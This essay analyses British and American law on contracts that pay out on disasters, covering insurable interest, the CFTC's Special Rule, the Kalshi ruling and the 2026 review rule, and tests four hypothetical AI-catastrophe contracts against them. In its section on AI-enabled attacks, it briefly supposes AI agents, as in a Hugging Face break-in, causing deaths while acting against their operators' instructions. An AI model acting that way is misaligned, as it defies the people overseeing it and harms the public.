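A stranger who buys "Yes" on a disaster profits if it happens, while a factory owner who insures against the same disaster only recovers a loss. Lawmakers have responded to that difference in two ways. In 1774 Britain restricted who could buy, by letting people insure a life only if they would lose something from the death. The United States has mostly restricted which events an exchange may offer contracts on, and lets anyone trade the contracts it allows.

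### Insurance on a stranger's life

In eighteenth-century London, people took out insurance on the lives of politicians and other public figures they had never met, in effect betting on when they would die. The Life Assurance Act 1774 made such policies void. A buyer now needed an insurable interest, meaning that they stood to lose something by the death, and could not recover more than that interest was worth. A creditor could insure the life of a man who owed him £500, but only for £500. Parliament applied the same rule to insurance on "any other event", with an exception for ships and goods.

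American judges took a similar view. In *Grigsby v. Russell* (1911), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a policy bought without an insurable interest, meaning something to lose if the insured person dies, gives its holder "a sinister counter interest" in the death. But the Supreme Court let a man who needed money for an operation sell his own life policy to a doctor, so the requirement applied only to whoever first took out the policy.

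Futures exchanges never had to check whether their customers stood to lose money from the event a contract covered. In 1992 the CFTC approved catastrophe insurance futures, which rose in value with the losses that insurers reported from storms and other disasters. Insurers could buy them for protection, but a speculator with no property at risk could also buy them and profit from a hurricane.

Between 1974 and 2000, an exchange had to show the CFTC that each new contract was not contrary to the public interest. The agency took this to include an economic purpose such as hedging. It never blocked a contract for failing the test, according to its *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), the June proposal that led to the new rule.

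Congress dropped the requirement in 2000. Since then an exchange has been able to certify that a contract complies with the law and list it the next business day. The exchange must still avoid contracts that people could easily manipulate, which would be a serious obstacle to listing a contract on whether one company's AI system misbehaves.

### The Special Rule of 2010

Congress wrote the Special Rule into the Dodd–Frank Act, its response to the financial crisis of 2008. The rule lets the CFTC block an event contract that it finds contrary to the public interest, if the contract involves one of these:

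- activity that is unlawful under any federal or state law
- terrorism
- assassination
- war
- gaming
- a similar activity that the CFTC adds by regulation (by June 2026 it had added none)

Senator Blanche Lincoln, who wrote the rule, told the Senate that it would stop people from using new markets to "profit from devastating events". She also wanted to prevent gambling through futures exchanges, and gave the Super Bowl as an example.

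That summer Congress also blocked one kind of contract outright. In June 2010 the CFTC had approved contracts on how much money a film would take in its opening weekend. To guard against insider trading, the exchange promised to require internal barriers at studios that traded and to ban their employees who compiled the box-office figures from trading. Hollywood objected anyway, and the contracts never traded, because a month later Congress removed box-office receipts from the legal definition of a commodity, which otherwise excludes only onions. An exchange listing contracts on AI catastrophe would want similar safeguards for staff at AI companies.

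Congress therefore knew how to ban contracts on a subject completely, but for war and terrorism it wrote that the CFTC "may determine" that a contract is contrary to the public interest, which leaves the agency a choice.

Regulation 40.11, which the CFTC adopted in 2011, is worded more strictly than the statute. It forbids exchanges from listing any contract that "involves, relates to, or references" terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or unlawful activity. The law firm Cahill calls this a ban, and notes that the regulation neither defined the five activities nor required the statute's public-interest analysis. The CFTC now maintains that it always treated the regulation as a power to review individual contracts, since a flat ban would conflict with the statute. But in its 2011 announcement, the agency wrote that it had "determined to prohibit contracts" based on the listed activities,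 which suggests otherwise.

The agency used the power to block contracts only twice, in 2012 and 2023, and both cases concerned elections. It had never decided in a formal order whether a contract on war or mass death was contrary to the public interest.

### What the Kalshi ruling changed

The 2023 case nevertheless matters for catastrophe contracts. Kalshi wanted to offer contracts on which party would control each house of Congress. The CFTC blocked them, arguing that anyone who bought one was gambling, and that many states outlaw betting on elections. In September 2024 a federal judge, Jia Cobb, overturned that decision. She read the law to mean that a contract involves a listed activity only if the event itself is that kind of activity, regardless of what the buyer is doing. Otherwise, she reasoned, every event contract would count as gaming, because every buyer risks money on something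 uncertain.

Ward (2024), in *CFTC "Special Rule" Interpretation Led to an October Surprise*, reports that an appeals court on 2 October, a month before the presidential election, let Kalshi offer the contracts. The CFTC dropped its appeal in May 2025.

Kalshi won because an election is not a game. Under the same reading, a contract on a bombing would involve a listed activity, since a bombing is plainly terrorism. Cobb did not consider whether Kalshi's contracts were contrary to the public interest, because she had already found that they involved none of the listed activities.

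While that case was under way, the CFTC proposed a ban on contracts involving any of the listed activities. The 2024 proposal would have treated them as contrary to the public interest "as a category", so the agency would no longer have had to assess them one at a time, according to WilmerHale's *Divided CFTC Releases Gaming Event Contract Rule Proposal* (2024). The CFTC withdrew the proposal in February 2026, under a new administration. In the announcement (CFTC, 2026), its chairman, Michael Selig, dismissed the proposal as a "frolic into merit regulation", meaning that officials would have been judging which contracts deserved to exist.

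### The rule approved in December 2026

The CFTC asked for ideas in March 2026, received about 3,500 comments, and published a new proposal on 12 June. Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026) reports that the agency approved the final version on 4 December. EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) suggests that the final rule kept the main parts of the June proposal, including the test for which contracts the agency can review, the definition of gaming, the timetable, and the principle that no subject is banned automatically.

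The test depends on settlement. A contract involves war, for example, if something that happens within a war decides whether it pays. It does not involve war merely because a war would move its price. The CFTC gave these examples in June:

| What the contract settles on | Listed activity |
|---|---|
| The Islamic State kills more than ten civilians in an attack in Baghdad | Terrorism |
| A politically motivated cyberattack shuts down New York's electricity transmission for over 24 hours | Terrorism |
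| The government tightens screening at certain airports | None |
| Russia strikes a target in Kyiv with a missile or drone | War |
| The price of Brent crude oil closes above $120 a barrel | None |
| A set volume of oil passes through the Strait of Hormuz | None |
| A named person commits a murder | Unlawful activity |
| A court convicts a named person of fraud | None |

The agency intended to read the violent categories broadly. A single military strike counts as war even if nobody has declared one, and so does civil unrest by organised groups. Terrorism includes cyberattacks that cause serious disruption. Any intentional killing of an individual outside the United States counts as assassination, whether or not the victim is famous. (The New York example is odd, because elsewhere the proposal confines terrorism to events abroad and treats attacks at home as unlawful activity. An exchange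 would gain nothing from the inconsistency, since both are on the list.)

If a contract involves a listed activity, the agency asks whether it is contrary to the public interest. It weighs the contract's usefulness for hedging and price discovery against the danger that the contract will settle wrongly, that someone will manipulate it or trade on confidential information, and that the exchange can't police it properly. EconoTimes reports that the agency will consider these factors together and expects contracts that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war to fail "in the overwhelming majority of cases".

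For those three subjects, the rule is therefore close to a ban in its results. The procedure is quite different, because the agency has to act against each contract, or group of contracts, before a deadline:

1. The exchange certifies its contract and lists it, or submits it for approval. The CFTC has 10 days from listing to begin a review.
2. By day 15 of the review, the agency must send the exchange its concerns in writing.
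3. By day 30, the exchange may reply and offer to change the contract or add safeguards.
4. By day 60, the agency's head of market oversight may recommend a decision, if its general counsel agrees. The exchange has until day 70 to respond.
5. By day 90, the Commission may issue an order blocking the contract. If it issues none, the contract can stay on the market.

The agency can extend the review only if the exchange requests or agrees to an extension. According to the June proposal, the agency also cannot use the Special Rule to force an exchange to suspend trading during the review. It can request a suspension, and it expects some exchanges to comply. An exchange that refused could keep a contract open for up to 100 days, counting the 10 before the review begins. A contract on whether an attack will happen next month would settle long before then.

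The June proposal would partly address this by letting the CFTC review similar contracts together and issue one order covering all of them. That would make it harder for an exchange to replace each expired contract with a nearly identical one. If an order came while a contract was still open, the traders' positions would be closed out.

The rule takes effect 60 days after the government publishes it in the Federal Register. On 4 December the text still needed technical corrections, so the rule can't take effect before February 2027. The 2011 wording remains in force until it does.

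### When only one possible cause is on the list

Most catastrophes that people want to bet on could happen in several ways. A collapse in world population might follow a natural pandemic, an engineered one or a nuclear war, and only some of these causes are on the CFTC's list.

In June, the CFTC said it would treat a contract as involving terrorism, war or assassination if one of these could make it pay out, even if the contract never mentioned that activity and could also pay out for innocent reasons. An exchange could avoid this only by writing terms that ruled out the forbidden cause. The agency feared that exchanges would otherwise escape the rule by using vague wording.

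The main example was a contract on whether Nicolás Maduro would be out of office by a certain date. The contract involves assassination because somebody might assassinate him. An exchange could avoid this by paying only if he left through electoral defeat, resignation, constitutional removal, a negotiated departure or natural death. Similarly, a contract on whether Iran's uranium enrichment facilities still work involves war, because bombs could stop them working, but a contract on whether Iran demolishes a facility under a diplomatic agreement does not.

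EconoTimes' account of the final rule doesn't mention this part of the proposal, so it isn't certain that the agency kept it. Dropping it would greatly affect catastrophe contracts, probably more than anything else in the rule.

Exclusions of this kind can deny full payment to traders who forecast correctly. When American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February 2026, Kalshi had an open contract on whether he would leave office. Its terms made an exception for death, so Kalshi settled the contract at its price just before he died and did not pay "Yes" holders the full dollar. Many of them were furious, but Kalshi didn't want anyone to profit from his death.

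Such an exception also changes what the price means before anyone dies. Suppose Khamenei had a 10% chance of resigning and a 30% chance of being killed. Someone who read the price as his chance of leaving office would expect it to be 40 cents. But if the contract settles at the latest price when he dies, a trader who expects him to be killed has little reason to bid that high. The price mainly reflects his chance of resigning if he survives, which is 10/70, or about 14%.

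### Four possible AI contracts

No AI catastrophe contract has yet gone through the new review, so the results below are inferences. They assume that the final rule keeps the June treatment of contracts with several possible causes, and that the CFTC reasons by analogy with its own examples.

| The contract pays if | Closest example from June | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| People use AI in an attack that kills at least 1,000 | An Islamic State attack in Baghdad | Blocked |
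| World population falls by 10%, from any cause | Maduro leaves office by any route | Blocked unless the terms exclude war and terrorism |
| Insured losses from AI exceed $10 billion in a year | The price of oil passes $120 | Probably allowed |
| The US government orders a halt to AI training | Airports tighten their screening | Allowed |

A contract on **deaths from an AI-enabled attack** is the easiest case. An attack inside the United States would be unlawful activity, and one abroad would usually be terrorism or war, whether or not the attackers used AI. The contract would have some value for hedging, but the agency expects to reject almost every contract that settles directly on killing, as this one does.

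The answer is less clear if no human ordered the attack. If agents like those in the Hugging Face break-in caused deaths, the deaths might not result from any crime, because criminal law generally applies to people and companies, and many offences require intent or recklessness. The June definition of war includes violence by "organized groups", but it was presumably written with groups of people in mind.

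A contract limited to deaths caused by an AI system acting against its operator's instructions might therefore fall outside the list. That would be strange, because such deaths are much closer to what people with a high p(doom) fear than a terrorist attack aided by a chatbot is. The CFTC could close the gap by adding a similar activity to the list. It could also object, without using the Special Rule, that a few engineers could manipulate the contract.

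The CFTC would probably treat a contract on a 10% fall in world population as it treated the one on Maduro's departure. The population would fall because people had died, and in a war those deaths would be part of the war. An exchange could argue that population is a statistic, like the volume of oil passing through the Strait of Hormuz, and that a war would merely affect it. That argument has some merit, because the CFTC never explained exactly why oil shipments differ from a working uranium facility. But oil shipments are ordinary commerce, and they can stop without an attack.

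The exchange could then exclude war, terrorism and assassination from the terms. Suppose traders see these chances of such a fall by 2050:

| Cause | Today | After a diplomatic crisis |
|---|---|---|
| War | 4% | 8% |
| Terrorism | 2% | 2% |
| Natural pandemic or accident | 2% | 2% |
| Total | 8% | 12% |
| Chance that the permitted contract pays | 2% | 2% |

The crisis raises the danger by half, but the chance of a payout doesn't change. An AI catastrophe could belong in any of these rows, since a military AI might start a war, a terrorist might use AI to design a virus, or a laboratory's AI might cause an accident. The contract would cover only the accident, and a judge would have to establish the cause after 800 million deaths. Martin Rees and Steven Pinker could not establish the cause of a pandemic that left the world's laboratories and governments intact.

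A contract on insured losses from AI resembles the catastrophe futures of 1992. It settles on a sum of money that insurers report, much as an oil contract settles on a price that an exchange publishes. Some losses could come from a terrorist's cyberattack, and a cautious exchange might exclude those. War would be less of a problem because insurance policies commonly exclude it already.

Even if the CFTC decided that the contract involved terrorism, the exchange would have a good case on the public interest. Insurers could use the contract to hedge, and one dishonest trader would find it hard to cause $10 billion in claims. The bigger problem would be measuring total claims, which might rise because insurers had sold more cover rather than because AI had done more harm.

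The June examples leave little doubt about a contract on an order halting AI training. Such an order is a lawful administrative act, even if officials issue it in response to a terrorist attack. Several people would know about the order in advance, and some could influence its timing. But the Special Rule's public-interest factors, including the misuse of confidential information, apply only to contracts that involve a listed activity, so the exchange would have to deal with these insiders under its ordinary duties to prevent manipulation and monitor trading.

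Bets through the bond market face even fewer obstacles. The Special Rule has an exception that cites a nonexistent section of the law. The CFTC considers this a drafting error and reads the exception as covering changes in interest rates, currencies, share indexes and measures of the wider economy. On that reading, the agency couldn't use the Special Rule against a contract on whether the ten-year real yield will pass 5%, even if every buyer expected the world to end.

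A regulated exchange could therefore list contracts on how insurers and governments respond to AI, but very few on how many people AI might kill. Contracts on insured losses and government orders are also easier to settle, so an exchange would have reason to prefer them whatever the law allowed. But they are only proxies for the harm itself, so they carry the usual basis risk that payouts won't match it.

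### The 2026 disputes and the bills in Congress

By the time the CFTC published its proposal, war contracts had become a political issue. In March 2026, Polymarket withdrew a contract on whether a nuclear weapon would be detonated, after public criticism. But most of the anger was about the Iran war and the suspicion that officials or soldiers were betting on it.

Senator Adam Schiff and Representative Mike Levin responded in March with the DEATH BETS Act. Their bill would forbid registered exchanges from listing contracts on terrorism, assassination, war or an individual's death, and would leave the CFTC no discretion. It would stop a contract on deaths from an AI-enabled attack. It is less clear whether it would cover a contract on world population, which concerns many deaths rather than a particular person's.

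Other members of Congress thought the CFTC already had enough power. On 30 April eight senators, including Jeff Merkley, wrote to the agency asking it to ban all contracts on elections, war, military action, terrorism and sport. A Native American tribe argued that existing law already required the agency to ban contracts on the listed activities, and that it should keep its 2011 regulation unchanged.

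The trading firm Susquehanna and an industry group, the Coalition for Prediction Markets, instead wanted the agency to decide contract by contract, and the coalition argued that the statute required this. The final rule adopts that procedure. It still gives the senators most of what they wanted on war and terrorism, if the agency rejects such contracts as often as it expects to.

Lincoln wrote to the agency on the same day as the senators. Sixteen years after the debate, she still wanted to prohibit contracts that refer directly to specific terrorist acts, assassinations of named people and military operations. But she thought contracts that help people manage "real economic exposure" should be legal. She now counted the Super Bowl among events with strong commercial value, although in 2010 she had used it as an example of pure gambling. Her newer standard would allow a contract on insured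 AI losses but not one on an AI-enabled massacre.

### What other sites can list

The Special Rule applies only to exchanges and clearing houses registered with the CFTC, so the agency can't use its 90-day review to remove a contract from a foreign exchange. Polymarket's main international exchange operates offshore and has listed contracts on American raids, Iranian strikes and the fall of governments, which a registered exchange would now struggle to defend. American law can still apply to the traders, and prosecutors have charged Gannon Ken Van Dyke over bets on Polymarket.

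Prediction websites that don't use real money have even more freedom. Manifold and Metaculus still host questions on human extinction, and winning points gives users little incentive to kill anyone.

The CFTC lets two small non-profit research markets take real money for educational purposes without registering as exchanges, provided that they limit how much each trader can risk. The Iowa Electronic Markets have operated this way since 1992, and PredictIt since 2014. A similar arrangement might suit a small market on AI risks, because low stakes remove most of the incentive to cause harm. But the CFTC bars even PredictIt from listing contracts on war, terrorism or assassination, so it evidently didn't think that limiting stakes was enough to make those subjects acceptable.

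### The case for a ban and the case against

If the CFTC expects to reject nearly every contract on terrorism, assassination and war, a ban would block few contracts that the agency might otherwise have allowed. It would also prevent the hundred days of trading that an exchange can get while the agency deliberates. Exchanges now list so many new contracts that an agency with limited staff could easily miss a bad one, and under the new rule any contract it misses stays on the market.

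A ban would also suit people who object to betting on deaths, whatever the consequences of the betting. They don't want an official to decide that a particular bet on a massacre is useful enough for hedging.

The best argument against a ban is that it could be worded too broadly. A ban limited to contracts that settle on an act of killing would do little damage, but a broad one, like the 2011 regulation, would also cover contracts that merely relate to war or refer to terrorism. An insurer's hedge against AI losses could be prohibited if some of those losses came from a terrorist's cyberattack. Taken literally, the ban could even cover a contract on airport screening. Exchanges would probably avoid anything doubtful, since they pay to design a contract even if the agency then blocks it.

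Opponents of a ban also argue that it would destroy useful information. That loss is probably small for contracts on individual attacks, because the people who know most about an attack are the plotters and the officials trying to stop them, and neither group can lawfully trade on what it knows.

The fear that someone will cause a disaster to win a bet makes sense for the murder of one politician, which a single gunman could carry out, but very little sense for enormous losses such as a 10% fall in world population. The bettor would have to help kill 800 million people, and could collect only if the exchange, the courts and the dollar survived. In its June reasoning, the CFTC nevertheless treats a population contract with no stated cause the same way as a contract on Maduro's departure. A more sensible test would be whether any trader could plausibly cause the event, and whether the winnings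 could make that worthwhile.

Lawmakers could also return to the idea behind the 1774 Act and restrict who may buy. In December 2020, an exchange called ErisX proposed contracts on American football games that only large traders with a commercial connection to the games could use, such as bookmakers and stadium owners. The CFTC began a review, and ErisX withdrew the contracts the day before the deadline. According to one commissioner, the staff had already drafted an order to prohibit them. That case concerned gaming, so it doesn't show how the agency would treat a similar restriction on a disaster contract.

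For AI losses, such a restriction would let a hospital chain buy "Yes" but bar anyone with no loss to insure. Anyone could still sell, just as an eighteenth-century insurer needed no interest in the life it insured. This would remove most of the incentive to cause harm, but it would also bias the price downward. A sceptic who thought the contract overpriced could sell it and push the price down, while a worried AI researcher who thought it underpriced could buy only if they owned something that the disaster would damage.

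The Life Assurance Act 1774 requires buyers to have an interest in the event they insure against, but this excludes almost nobody if the disaster is large enough. English law has long accepted that people have an unlimited interest in their own lives, and everyone alive would have something to lose from a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, so by the Act's logic anyone could buy a contract on it.
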